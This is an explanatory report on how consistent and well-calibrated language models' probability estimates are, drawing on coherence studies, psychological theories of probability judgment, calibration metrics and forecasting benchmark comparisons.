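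## How often do models' probabilities fail to fit together, and why?

Models often give probabilities that don't fit together when asked related questions in separate conversations. The gaps range from a fraction of a percentage point, too small to notice in a scenario table, to about 20 points. They depend on the model, the wording of the question, and the rest of the prompt.

### Fourteen questions about one stock

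In September 2026, Andrews and Sarkar published a test of 15 models. They chose 50 trading days from the second half of 2025 and two stocks for each day, giving 100 cases. In each case, the model saw the stock's daily returns for the previous 60 days and had to forecast the next one. The forecast covered four ranges: a large fall, a small fall, a small rise and a large rise. A large move was at least about one standard deviation, a measure of how much the stock's returns usually vary.

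Four ranges make 14 outcomes: the ranges themselves, six pairs (such as "a small fall or a small rise") and four groups of three (such as "anything but a large fall"). Anyone who sets a probability for each range can work out the other ten by addition. But the model answered each question in a new session, without access to its other answers.

Andrews and Sarkar scored each set of probabilities by its guaranteed betting profit per dollar staked. A score of 0.01 means at least one of the 14 probabilities must change by a full percentage point to make the set coherent.

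GPT-OSS-120B, a model from OpenAI that anyone can download, had the best average score, 0.002, or 0.2 points. Its gap was at least 0.1 points in 48 of the 100 cases, at least 0.5 points in 15, and at least 1 point in 6. These gaps are small, but they are too large to come from rounding. The models gave answers to four decimal places, so rounding accounts for at most 0.005 points. The set that had 81.67% where its own figures implied 78.33% was one of the worst cases, with a gap of 1.1 points.

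At the other end, Mistral Small 3.2 had an average score of 0.199, about a hundred times higher. That is as inconsistent as giving a 70% chance that a stock will rise and a 70% chance that it won't.

GPT-OSS-120B was more consistent than all 13 other models, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are newer and much more capable in general. Andrews and Sarkar left each model on its provider's default reasoning setting, which may account for some of the differences.

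The models differed far less in accuracy than in consistency, with average Brier scores all between 0.197 and 0.216. The scores had little room to differ because nobody can predict tomorrow's return on a stock very well. If returns followed a bell curve, a forecaster who knew only that would score about 0.205. The data separate 101 of the 105 pairs of models on consistency, but only 32 on accuracy.

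The two rankings still agree closely, with a rank correlation of 0.91, so the more consistent models also tended to be more accurate. Large inconsistencies alone could produce much of this agreement, since a probability that is 20 points too high or too low adds 0.04 to its expected Brier score. Some models' training data also runs past the end of 2025 and may include the actual returns. A model that had memorized them would be both accurate and consistent.

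### What widens the gaps

Andrews and Sarkar then varied the questions and the prompt, using only GPT-OSS-120B.

Questions that link several events made the model less consistent. When the prompt showed two stocks instead of one, even the model's answers about a single stock fitted together less well. Adding 16 questions about both stocks at once, such as whether both would fall a lot, raised the average inconsistency score by another 0.0024.

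Adding questions to a list can't lower its score, so Andrews and Sarkar also compared eight-question sets. In one kind of set, four joint questions split a single outcome, stock A falling a lot, by whether stock B falls a lot, falls a little, rises a little or rises a lot. The four answers must add up to the probability that stock A falls a lot. In the other kind, the four joint questions concern different outcomes, so no such sum applies. The sets with the extra sum scored about 0.001 higher for two stocks and 0.002 higher for two days of the same stock. Scenario analyses often have this structure, for example when a model estimates the probability of price cuts with and without staff cuts.

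Distant events were also harder. For questions about a single trading day two, five or ten years ahead, the average score was between 0.007 and 0.008, more than three times the average for questions about the next day.

Irrelevant remarks also had a large effect. Andrews and Sarkar added one of seven short notes from the person asking, and six of the seven made the answers significantly less consistent. One note was "I had coffee this morning, by the way." Others mentioned a phone battery at 70%, savings invested in the company, or fear about what the stock might do. The two most damaging were a note expressing optimism and one in which the user admitted to knowing little about forecasting, then guessed 70%. The worst notes increased inconsistency about tenfold.

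A remark like the last one could keep the probabilities from adding up to 100% by pulling every answer in the same direction. If a model would otherwise give 30% for one outcome and 70% for its complement, and the user's guess raises only the first number to 40%, the total becomes 110%.

Relevant information had mixed effects on consistency. Including a count of the past returns in each range made the answers more consistent. Naming the company made them slightly less consistent, and adding a news headline about it made them much less consistent. Consistency also fell sharply when the prompt told the model to count the past returns in each range, start from those shares and then apply judgment, perhaps because the model applied its judgment differently in each session. People who ask for scenario analyses usually supply names, news and opinions, so their prompts are more like the ones that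 reduced consistency than like the bare table of returns.

The inconsistency also depended on how the questions were grouped. Asking about an outcome and its complement together reduced it, while pairing less closely related outcomes increased it. When all 14 questions were in one prompt, the inconsistency almost disappeared, and rounding could explain most of what was left.

### Three labels for one text

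In another study from September 2026, Li and colleagues found errors in both directions. They asked models to classify a text provided to them, not to forecast, so the study is evidence about how models handle words such as "not" and "or", and only indirectly about how they predict.

Each of the study's 160 items has three possible labels, exactly one of which is correct. In 100 items, the system reads two sentences and judges whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In the other 60, it reads passages from a medical paper and judges whether they support the answer "yes", "no" or "maybe" to a research question. For each label X, the system gives the probability that the correct label is X, that it is not X, and that it is one of the other two, Y or Z.

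Li and colleagues tested Jev, a system from the company TypeSafe that returns probabilities instead of text, and the language model Qwen3.8-27B. For Qwen, they recorded the probability it gave "yes" as its first token and the probability it wrote in its answer. Since exactly one of the three labels applies, coherent answers must average one third for "Is it X?" and two thirds for the other two questions.

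| Question | Coherent average | Jev | Qwen, first token | Qwen, written |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is it X? | 33.3% | 38.0% | 23.8% | 34.2% |
| Is it not X? | 66.7% | 67.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| Is it Y or Z? | 66.7% | 62.4% | 43.5% | Not asked |

Jev's probabilities for the three labels add up to 114% on average, and to more than 100% on 159 of the 160 items. Qwen's first-token probabilities add up to 71% on average, and to less than 100% on 132 items.

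The first-token probabilities were especially bad with negation. In 196 of 480 pairs, they favoured "no" both for a statement and for its opposite. When the label was "entailment", meaning that the first sentence implies the second, Qwen gave on average an 11% chance that it applied and a 42% chance that it didn't. Jev's pairs added up to totals that were off from 100% by 6.4 points on average. Most of the error came from uncertain cases, where the average was 14 points, compared with 2 points where Jev was most confident.

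Qwen's written probabilities, the kind chatbot users see, fit together better than its first-token ones. For about 88% of the pairs, the probabilities of a statement and its opposite added up to within 10 points of 100%. The rest were often badly wrong, and in 47 pairs Qwen gave "yes" the higher probability for both. The direction of the error also depended on the subject, so the errors nearly cancel out in the table. The written probabilities for the three labels added up to about 91% on average for the sentence pairs and about 122% for the medical papers.

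### From GPT-4 to GPT-5

In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) found the same kind of problem in earlier models. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two versions of Meta's LLaMA-2 on 24 pairs of events. Half the pairs were about the weather on a random day in England, such as "rainy" and "cold", and half were about politics, the economy and society, with events such as Greece leaving the EU.

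Researchers combined the models' probability estimates into expressions that should equal zero. One was P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B), which has two positive terms and two negative ones. Another was P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B), which has two positive terms and one negative. As in earlier studies of people, the errors were larger when positive terms outnumbered negative ones by more. The larger model in each family came closer to zero, but none was fully coherent.

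A year later, models still often gave inconsistent probabilities. In *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, Freedman and Toni (2025) gave seven models uncertain historical and scientific claims, along with a negated, a more specific and a more general version of each. When asked directly, GPT-4o gave a claim and its negation probabilities that added up to less than 90% or more than 110% in 59% of cases. The smaller Llama 3 did so in 94%. GPT-4o gave the more specific version a lower probability only 66% of the time, but this overstates the problem because Freedman and Toni counted equal probabilities as failures.

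GPT-5's probabilities fit together far better than people's in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026). The study used 78 questions that Americans had answered before the 2020 presidential election, such as how likely Joe Biden was to win both Ohio and Missouri. GPT-5 answered them 553 times, each time in the role of a different participant. The probabilities of Trump and Biden winning the same state should add up to about 100%. People's totals differed from 100% by an average of 25 percentage points, compared with 0.004 points for GPT-5.

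GPT-5 did less well when the questions joined two events. In 18.8% of cases, it gave two events together a higher probability than one of them alone, which psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. People did so in 58.5% of cases. GPT-5's rate fell to 12.9% in a version that asked about the 2028 election instead of the 2020 one, with parties in place of candidates, so having the 2020 result in its training data doesn't explain its advantage over people.

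GPT-5's near-perfect score on complements doesn't show that it would be consistent across separate conversations, because it was always shown its seven most recent questions and answers. The six questions about a single state came first, so when GPT-5 estimated Trump's chance in Ohio, any estimate it had already given for Biden there was still visible. All six had dropped out of view by the eighth of the remaining 72 questions. GPT-5 was much less consistent when the related answers were mostly out of view. Imannezhad and colleagues expected the number of visible answers to matter little, but they didn't vary it.

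The best evidence on current models in separate conversations comes from Andrews and Sarkar and from Potash. Potash's two most consistent models had average gaps of less than two points. The best models have clearly improved since 2024, but models don't all follow a single trend, and Mistral Small 3.2 still had very large gaps in 2026.

### Naming a possibility makes it seem likelier

Psychologists were studying totals above 100% in people long before language models existed. One explanation is support theory, which Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler set out in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people judge descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has a certain amount of support, s, which depends on the evidence that comes to mind. The judged probability of A rather than B is:

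P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

A description that lists specific possibilities usually has more support than a general description of the same event. Tversky and Koehler called replacing the general description with the list "unpacking".

Suppose the firm in the invented example can end the year with fewer employees, the same number or more, and each outcome has a support of 2 when somebody names it. A manager judging "fewer employees" compares it with a vague "anything else", which might have a support of 3 instead of 4. The judged probability is 2 / (2 + 3), or 40%. If the manager judges the other two outcomes the same way, the three probabilities total 120%. But "fewer employees" and "not fewer employees" get 40% and 60%, which add up to 100%. Support theory therefore predicts that the probabilities of an outcome and its complement will add up to 100%, while those for longer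 lists of outcomes will total more than 100%.

Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, found this pattern among doctors. They described a 67-year-old man who had just had a heart attack, and asked each of 52 doctors for the probability of one of four prognoses:

| Prognosis | Average probability |
| --- | --- |
| Dies in hospital | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
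| Lives for one to ten years | 55% |
| Lives for more than ten years | 69% |
| Total | 164% |

When medical students judged only whether the same patient would survive his hospital stay, one group put survival at 78% and another put death at 21%, for a total of 99%.

Unpacking can distort a list even when its total is correct. Redelmeier and colleagues asked doctors to diagnose a woman with abdominal pain and told them that the probabilities had to add up to 100%. When the list had two named diagnoses and "none of the above", the doctors gave gastroenteritis an average of 31%. When the list had three more diagnoses, that average was 16%, and the share for everything outside the original two rose from 50% to 69%.

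Political experts are prone to the same error. In the main part of the research behind Philip Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), experts rated three possible outcomes of a political or economic question from 0 to 10. The ratings had to total 10, so the probabilities could not add up to more than 100%. In separate exercises, Tetlock had experts work through detailed scenarios, and their probabilities rose until mutually exclusive outcomes totaled more than 100%. People who ask a chatbot to explore many futures in detail and then rate each one follow a similar procedure.

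### Noise and sampling

Other psychologists argue that people reason correctly about probability but work from faulty material. Costello and Watts (2014), in *Surprisingly Rational*, assume that someone judging an event recalls past cases, counts those in which it happened and sometimes misreads one. If the chance of misreading a case is d, the average estimate of a probability P is:

P × (1 − d) + (1 − P) × d = P + d(1 − 2P)

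The first part covers cases where the event happened and the person reads them correctly, and the second covers cases where the person wrongly thinks the event happened. These errors don't cancel out when the event is rare, because there are more chances to add a false case than to miss a true one. With d at 10%, a true probability of 20% becomes 26% on average and 80% becomes 74%, so every estimate moves towards 50%.

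For two complementary outcomes, the errors cancel and the probabilities add up to 100% on average. For n mutually exclusive outcomes that cover every possibility, the average total is 1 + (n − 2)d. If d is 10%, three outcomes add up to 110% on average, and four add up to 120%.

The same errors can cause the conjunction fallacy. If the true probabilities of "A" and "A and B" are close, a few misreadings can push the estimate for "A and B" above the estimate for "A". In the simplest version of the model, this happens at most half the time, so GPT-5's rate of 18.8% is within the limit.

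In the Bayesian sampler, a rival account, the person imagines or recalls N cases and combines them with a prior expectation that counts as 2β extra cases, half with the event and half without. With ten cases and a β of 1, an event that occurs in two of the ten gets (2 + 1) / (10 + 2), or 25%, instead of 20%. The average estimate is:

P × N / (N + 2β) + β / (N + 2β)

This is Costello and Watts's formula with d equal to β / (N + 2β). The two accounts therefore predict the same average totals, although in Costello and Watts's account they result from mistakes and in the other from sensible caution about small samples.

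The two accounts differ on how much repeated answers should vary. In Costello and Watts's version, the variation is the same for every event, whereas in the sampler it is greatest for probabilities near 50%. Zhu and Griffiths put the same questions to their models five times and found the most variation near 50%, which favours the sampler, though they accept that their results don't clearly separate the two accounts. They also conjecture that a language model might behave like a sampler because, under certain assumptions, predicting the next word is mathematically equivalent to Bayesian inference about whatever process produced the text.

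### How the explanations fit the model data

The results from Li and colleagues allow a direct comparison, although they come from classification questions and only two systems.

| | Total for two complements | Total for three exclusive labels | Effect of saying "Y or Z" instead of "not X" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Support theory | 100% | Above 100% | Raises the probability |
| Noise or Bayesian sampler | 100% | Above 100% | None |
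| Jev | 105% | 114% | Lowers it by 5 points |
| Qwen, first token | 74% | 71% | Lowers it by 6 points |
| Qwen, written | 105% | 103% | Not tested |

Jev comes closest to the human pattern, with totals slightly above 100% for two complements and further above it for three labels. The noise formula fits some of Jev's averages very well but not others. Jev's three-label total of 114% implies that d is 14%, so the formula predicts an average of 62.0% for both "Is it Y or Z?" and "Is it not X?". The actual averages were 62.4% and 67.4%. A d of 14% would also keep average estimates between 14% and 86%, yet Jev gives many answers outside that range.

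The same problem arises when the formula is applied to the doctors' estimates. Their probabilities for four prognoses total 164%, which would require a d of 32%, but they gave death in hospital only 14%.

Neither support theory nor the noise and sampling formulas can explain Qwen's first-token totals. In the formulas, d can't be negative, so the probabilities of three exclusive outcomes can't add up to less than 100% on average. A simpler description is that Qwen leans towards "no", with a probability of "yes" that is between a quarter and just over a third too low for all three kinds of question. The lean probably has to do with how Li and colleagues read off the probability, since the same model's written answers don't show it.

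In *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found that people's probabilities for two complementary possibilities sometimes total less than 100% and sometimes more, and they extended support theory to allow for both. A theory that allows both can accommodate Qwen's results, but it makes a weaker prediction about the next model's totals.

The absence of an unpacking effect counts against support theory, but not decisively. Every question in the study began with a paragraph that defined all three labels, so the system had already been given the alternatives that "not X" covers. A forecasting question such as "Will another company acquire the firm?" doesn't list the alternatives, so Li and colleagues' results don't rule out an unpacking effect there.

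Random variation between answers explains little of the inconsistency in these newer systems. When Andrews and Sarkar put the same questions to GPT-OSS-120B five times, 95% of the answers were identical in all five runs, and averaging the runs reduced the inconsistency only modestly. Jev's inconsistency on negated pairs was about five times what its variation between repeated answers could produce. These results don't entirely refute the noise formula, because with enough recalled cases the variation would average out while the pull towards 50% remained. They do show that getting the same answer to a repeated question is not evidence that a model's probabilities fit together.

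Imannezhad and colleagues suggest another mechanism for GPT-5. When GPT-5 gave two events together too high a probability, that probability almost always exceeded the probability of only one of the events. Some models of human judgment that use the mathematics of quantum theory predict this pattern. In these models, thinking about one event changes how a person judges the next, which can raise the joint probability above that of the less likely event but never above both. Imannezhad and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-5 may fit this pattern only because it makes so few errors.

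### Answers that never meet

A simpler cause is that a model answers separately asked questions without access to its other answers. When it estimates the chance that the firm won't cut its prices, it has no record of having put the chance of a price cut at 60% in another session. A change of wording can shift the answer, so the two probabilities may not add up to 100%.

The results from GPT-OSS-120B support this explanation. Its 14 answers fitted together almost perfectly when it had all the questions in one prompt, so it didn't lack the arithmetic ability to make them consistent. The doctors were in a similar position, because each judged only one prognosis and nobody had to make the four numbers add up.

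A model that answers each question in a separate session can't compare its answers, so inconsistencies go uncorrected. The separate sessions don't explain why the answers differ in the first place, because a forecaster with a settled view of the next day's return would give consistent answers even across 14 sessions. The models apparently form a somewhat different view each time, and the wording of the question, a user's guess or a tendency to say "no" then pushes the totals up or down.

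Putting the questions together doesn't always help either. Li and colleagues sent Jev all ten questions about an item in one request, and its answers changed no more than they did when the same request was repeated. Jev may handle each question separately even when they arrive together, but its design isn't public. A chatbot can use the numbers it has already written, but the poorly matched pairs in Andrews and Sarkar's test show that grouping questions may also make a model less consistent.

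Training may be part of the reason. Andrews and Sarkar point out that developers often reward a model for its answer to one question at a time, which doesn't necessarily encourage it to consider related questions. They propose rewarding sets of answers for fitting together.

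## How well calibrated are the probabilities, and how can that be measured?

To measure calibration, somebody has to collect many forecasts whose results have come in, group them by stated probability, and compare each group's probability with how often its events happened. Suppose a model has made one yes-or-no forecast for each of 50 unrelated firms:

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Events that happened | Share that happened | Gap |
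| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 20 | 3 | 15% | 5 points |
| 40% | 10 | 4 | 40% | 0 points |
| 70% | 10 | 5 | 50% | 20 points |
| 90% | 10 | 7 | 70% | 20 points |

The calibration error is the average gap, with each group weighted by its number of forecasts: (20 × 5 + 10 × 0 + 10 × 20 + 10 × 20) / 50 = 10 percentage points, or 0.10. Forecasters rarely repeat the same number, so researchers usually sort forecasts into ten bands, from 0–10% up to 90–100%.

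The Brier score is the average squared error of a set of forecasts, so lower is better. A 70% forecast scores 0.3² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. The squared errors in the table's four groups add up to 2.6, 2.4, 2.9 and 2.5, a total of 10.4, so the average over 50 forecasts is 0.208. Answering 50% every time would score 0.25.

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still have a poor Brier score. In the example, 19 of the 50 events happened. Someone who gave every firm 38% would have a calibration error of zero, but a Brier score of 0.38 × 0.62 = 0.236, because the forecasts would not separate likely events from unlikely ones. Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the score splits into three parts. For the table, they are:

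0.236 (uncertainty) − 0.045 (resolution) + 0.017 (miscalibration) = 0.208

Uncertainty depends only on how evenly the results divide between yes and no. Resolution is the credit for telling likely events from unlikely ones. Miscalibration is the average squared gap in the table, and perfect calibration would have improved this forecaster's score by only 0.017.

The Brier score also rewards forecasters for stating the probability they believe. If the true chance of an event is p and the forecast is q, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is lowest when q equals p. In an example from Yang and colleagues, the true chance is 60%. A forecaster who says 60% has an expected score of 0.24 and one who says 100% has an expected score of 0.40, although both forecast that the event is more likely than not.

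Small samples make calibration look worse than it is. When a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives each of ten unrelated events a 70% chance, five or fewer of them happen about 15% of the time. If the forecaster in the table were perfectly calibrated, luck alone would produce a calibration error of about 8 points on average, so the measured error of 10 points is almost no evidence of poor calibration.

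### Scoring the rows of a scenario analysis

When the outcomes overlap, each is scored as a separate yes-or-no question, so the 130% total in the invented table doesn't affect the score. Suppose the firm cuts its prices and its staff but stays independent. The forecasts of 60%, 50% and 20% then have squared errors of 0.16, 0.25 and 0.04, which average 0.15.

These three results are weaker evidence than three independent ones would be, though. If the rival turns out to be weak, the firm may avoid all three outcomes, and every forecast will look too high for the same reason. In an extreme case, ten outcomes forecast at 70% might all depend on whether there is a recession, so that either all ten happen or none does. Exactly seven could never happen, even if 70% was the correct probability for each.

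Statisticians have a rough formula for less extreme cases. A set of m outcomes with an average correlation of r provides about as much information as m / (1 + (m − 1)r) independent outcomes. With a correlation of 0.3, ten outcomes from one analysis provide less information than three independent ones. Checking one outcome from each of ten unrelated analyses is therefore better than checking ten outcomes from one.

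Conditional forecasts take even more data to check, because they can be scored only if the condition occurs. If a model makes 100 forecasts of the form "B if A", and each condition has a 10% chance, only about ten can be scored. Ten results spread over several probability bands show almost nothing about calibration. Getting as many results as in the table above would take about 500 such forecasts. The conditions that people most want to plan for, such as losing a main customer, are often rare.

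### What a bad total reveals in advance

Calibration normally has to wait for results, but a partition with the wrong total is an exception. Let the stated probabilities of its K outcomes be p₁ to p_K, with a sum of S. Let the results be o₁ to o_K, each 1 or 0. Exactly one outcome happens, so the results always add up to 1, and the average error is:

(1/K) × Σ(pᵢ − oᵢ) = (S − 1) / K

In the earlier partition with 50%, 40% and 25%, S is 1.15 and K is 3, so the probabilities are 5 points too high on average. If the first option happens, the errors are −50, +40 and +25 points. If the third happens, they are +50, +40 and −75 points. The errors add up to 15 points in both cases.

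The result limits how well calibrated a whole collection of answers can be. If a model's probabilities on many three-way questions sum to 1.15 on average, each probability is too high by an average of 5 points. Calibration error averages the size of the gaps regardless of direction, so it must be at least 5 points over those answers. The system called Jev gave probabilities for three labels that summed to 1.14 on average, so its calibration error on those answers had to be at least 4.7 points, whatever the correct labels were.

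When probabilities don't add up to 100%, the bad total is usually a small part of the overall error. If the probabilities of three options add up to 115%, lowering each by 5 points would improve the average Brier score by 0.05² = 0.0025, whichever option happens. Good models typically score around 0.1 to 0.2, so most of their error has other causes.

When exactly one of the listed outcomes must happen, a total of 100% is only weak evidence that the probabilities are well calibrated. The errors cancel out across the list, but they would for any split that totals 100%, including 98%, 1% and 1%. If the outcomes are mutually exclusive but might all fail to happen, the probabilities are too high by an average of at least (S − 1)/K, where S is their total and K is the number of outcomes. If the outcomes can overlap, the total doesn't show in advance whether the probabilities are too high or too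 low on average. The firm's 60%, 50% and 20% will prove 43 percentage points too high on average if none of the three happens, and 57 points too low if all of them do.

### Are models as accurate as the best human forecasters?

The best-known results of 2026 compare the overall accuracy of models and people and do not measure calibration separately. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had probably caught up with superforecasters on ForecastBench. The leading system at the time, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for news and combines forecasts from several models. The institute tested whether the system's results were consistent with it being as accurate as superforecasters and got a p-value of 0.41. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the p-values were between 0.14 and 0.16. None of these p-values is low enough to show a difference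 in accuracy, but they don't show that the accuracy is equal either.

The comparison is indirect because newer models have answered different questions from the superforecasters. ForecastBench therefore adjusts each Brier score for question difficulty. Bastani and colleagues noted in 2025 that GPT-4.5 shared no questions with the superforecasters, so their relative standing depended entirely on models that had answered some of the same questions as each.

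Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the parity claim. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has a stake in the answer, but its objections are reasonable. The human baseline is a single snapshot from 2024 of people who worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. Earlier experiments found that teams do better. Good Judgment also objects that many questions reward looking up data, and that an AI system might score well just by copying betting prices.

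The Forecasting Research Institute had already conceded that its extrapolation becomes less reliable with time, and had promised a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. It does not seem to have replied more fully, and no results from the new round had appeared by early December.

Metaculus provides a partial answer, because its contests compare bots with current professionals on questions that are still open. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, on a scale where 0 is a tie. The p-value was 0.935, so this is no evidence of a real difference. The professionals had led by between 9 and 20 points in 2024 and early 2025, but their lead shrank to 1.25 points in spring 2026. Good Judgment had cited these contests as showing that professionals led "by a large margin", which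 was true of the earlier ones. Four of the ten professionals still each beat every bot in the summer.

The objection about copying has held up better. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt, and it repeated the price exactly on 26 of 122 questions. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous forum post, tested whether any of ForecastBench's 527 forecasters had beaten the price they were given. After correcting for the number of tests, none had. The superforecasters hadn't either, so the result doesn't show that people do better, but a high score on those questions may depend little on a system's own judgment. A system has no market price to copy when a firm asks about the firm's next twelve months.

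These contests also mostly test specialised systems. Alexander puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind those systems. A chatbot that answers without searching for news is probably further behind.

### Three calibration studies

Yang and colleagues measured calibration directly with a test called Prophet Arena. It used 1,367 events from Kalshi, a US exchange where people bet on future events. The events contained 72,136 yes-or-no questions, about 53 per event. Some events allowed only one "yes" answer and others allowed several, but each question had its own forecast and result. The models received recent news and current market prices.

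Yang and colleagues tested 23 models. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and Grok 4 had calibration errors between 0.041 and 0.043, Llama 4 Scout had 0.060, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had 0.067. The market prices were slightly worse than all five, at 0.069, while weaker models had errors of up to about 0.2. The best-calibrated model, OpenAI's o3, differed from the worst mainly below 10% and above 90%, where o3 was almost always right.

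Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, reached a much more negative conclusion after testing five models on KalshiBench, a set of 300 questions from the same exchange. The models saw only each question and its rules. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest calibration error, at 0.120, and GPT-5.2 had the highest, at 0.395. Nel concludes that all five models are overconfident and that extended reasoning makes calibration worse.

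The figure for GPT-5.2 is probably wrong, for a reason that readers of scenario tables should recognise. The model seems to have reported its confidence in whichever answer it chose, instead of the probability of "yes". Nel's prompt asked for a "yes" or "no" and then for the model's confidence that the answer was "yes", but it also told the model that it should be correct about 70% of the time when it was 70% confident. GPT-5.2 gave a number above 50% on 299 of the 300 questions, although only 40% of the events happened. If these numbers were probabilities of "yes", nearly all its answers would have been "yes" and about 40% would have been right, but 65% were right.

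The model's probabilities were almost certainly its confidence in its own answer rather than the probability of "yes", so a "no" with 95% confidence was scored as a 95% chance of "yes". The numbers from DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-235B and Kimi-K2 show signs of the same mix-up, so these results give little support to the claim that reasoning harms calibration.

GPT-5.2 was still overconfident under the more plausible reading. Its average confidence was 80%, but only 65% of its answers were correct, and it was wrong on 28% of the questions where it was more than 90% confident. Claude's numbers mostly make sense as chances of "yes", so its calibration error of 0.120 is more believable. But a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gave the same 300 probabilities would have had a measured error of about 0.06 by chance.

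In the newest of the three studies, *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, Fezzi (2026) asked four models in October 2026 whether each of 675 late-stage cancer trials had run to completion. The calibration error was 0.064 for GPT-5.5, 0.083 for Gemini 3.6 Flash, 0.096 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.219 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. All four were too pessimistic, with average forecasts between 66% and 71%, while 75% of the trials finished.

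Claude had the best Brier score, 0.101 against GPT-5.5's 0.129, because it was better at distinguishing the two kinds of trial, even though its calibration error was larger. DeepSeek answered exactly 0% or 100% for 85% of the trials, and its score of 0.223 was worse than the 0.185 for giving every trial the same 75%. A standard statistical correction, fitted on one half of the trials and applied to the other, cut DeepSeek's calibration error to 0.024, so the error came largely from how it expressed its confidence.

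These figures may overstate how well the models forecast, because the trials were already over and the models may have seen the outcomes in training. The models could still name the exact registry number for 43% to 69% of the trials after the title and registry number were removed. All four models did much worse on 136 trials whose final status appeared after GPT-5.5's training data ended. Claude's chance of ranking a completed trial above a stopped one fell from 90% to 72%; random guessing would give 50%.

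### Why the verdicts differ

| Study | What the models saw | Questions | Calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yang and colleagues | News and market prices | Betting markets, 76% of events in sport | 0.041 to 0.067 for five models |
| Nel | The question and its rules | 300 from betting markets | 0.120 for Claude; 0.284 to 0.395 for the rest, inflated by a mix-up |
| Fezzi | The design and size of each trial | 675 cancer trials, already over | 0.064 to 0.219 for four models |

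Differences in the information the models had probably explain much of the gap between the first two studies. A model given a market price starts from a number that is already fairly well calibrated. Without prices or news, it has to rely on its training data, which may be months out of date. The two studies also used different models, and Nel's small sample and confusing prompt made the results look worse.

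Scores also depend on the mix of questions. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six models 3,000 questions from Polymarket, another betting site, with no other information. On questions settled after mid-2025, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192. Using the overall share of "yes" results as the forecast for every question would have scored about 0.216, so the models did better than that, but not by much. Newer versions did no better than older ones. The topic made a larger difference. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.205 on sport and 0.102 on geopolitics, although there were only 34 geopolitical questions.

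Brier scores from different studies are not directly comparable, because some sets of questions are easier to forecast. If 75% of events happen, forecasting 75% every time scores 0.19, and if 40% happen, forecasting 40% every time scores 0.24. A raw score means little unless it is compared with the score of a simple rule on the same questions.

Counting how often forecasts do worse than a constant 50% can mislead, because a forecast does worse whenever it leans towards the wrong side. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who always put 75% on the likelier side would do worse on about a quarter of the questions. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) tested eight leading models on 287 questions and found that, on about a quarter of them, the models did worse on average than a constant 50%. That result alone doesn't show that the models were poorly calibrated.

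### From test questions to scenarios

All of these studies use questions whose answers could be checked, usually soon after the forecast. Nel's 300 questions all closed within 46 days. A scenario in an analysis may have no agreed test for whether it happened, or its deadline may be decades away. For example, nobody can yet score AIRO's forecasts for 2050 and 2100. More often, the user makes a decision and never goes back to check the list.

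Vague and broad outcomes can also lead to a mistake that short, clearly defined questions may not reveal. FutureSearch's *Agents sometimes catastrophize* describes how Claude Opus 4.6 agents focused on the most extreme version of an outcome, correctly explained why it was unlikely, and then assigned that low probability to the whole range of possible versions.

In one case, the agent used the information available on 15 October 2025 to estimate a 15% chance that the United States would carry out at least one confirmed drone strike or airstrike inside Venezuela between that date and 31 December. It cited Venezuela's air defences, opposition in Congress and the region, and a troop presence too small for a full invasion. Most of these reasons had little to do with whether a small strike would happen. On 24 December, a CIA drone hit an empty dock and killed nobody, which was enough to resolve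 the question as "yes".

Another question was whether international inspectors would visit any Iranian nuclear site other than Bushehr in the last quarter of 2025. The agent gave 7%, citing the Iranian parliament's suspension of cooperation with the inspectors and the collapse of two agreements. But the dispute was mainly about access to the bombed enrichment sites. A visit to any of about 13 undamaged facilities also counted, and inspectors had been visiting some of them since August. A third agent gave 3% to direct talks between Israel and Lebanon. Its estimate was for formal peace negotiations, but the question resolved "yes" after civilian representatives of both countries met at a UN base.

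The agent confused nested outcomes when it estimated the probability of "a major attack" and reported it as the probability of "any attack". Consistency checks can easily miss this error, because giving 15% to both outcomes is coherent. In the invented table, "the firm cuts staff" covers everything from a few redundancies to mass layoffs, so a model that estimates only the chance of mass layoffs will give too low a probability.

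The evidence for this habit is limited. Any forecaster will sometimes give 15% to things that happen, and FutureSearch acknowledges the risk of hindsight bias in picking out failures. It reports that expert human forecasters identified the tendency, and that its fuller study used a stronger forecaster to find errors without knowing the outcomes. FutureSearch doesn't say how often the error occurs, or whether models newer than Opus 4.6 still make it. FutureSearch itself connects the habit to scenario analysis, where a question such as "what if a competitor enters our market?" covers many mild versions and a few dramatic ones.

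### A subject on which forecasters have been too cautious

Forecasters can be accurate in general but poorly calibrated on a particular subject. For example, forecasts of AI progress have been too low for several years. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares several groups' forecasts with what happened over 18 months, and finds that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts did somewhat better, and leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

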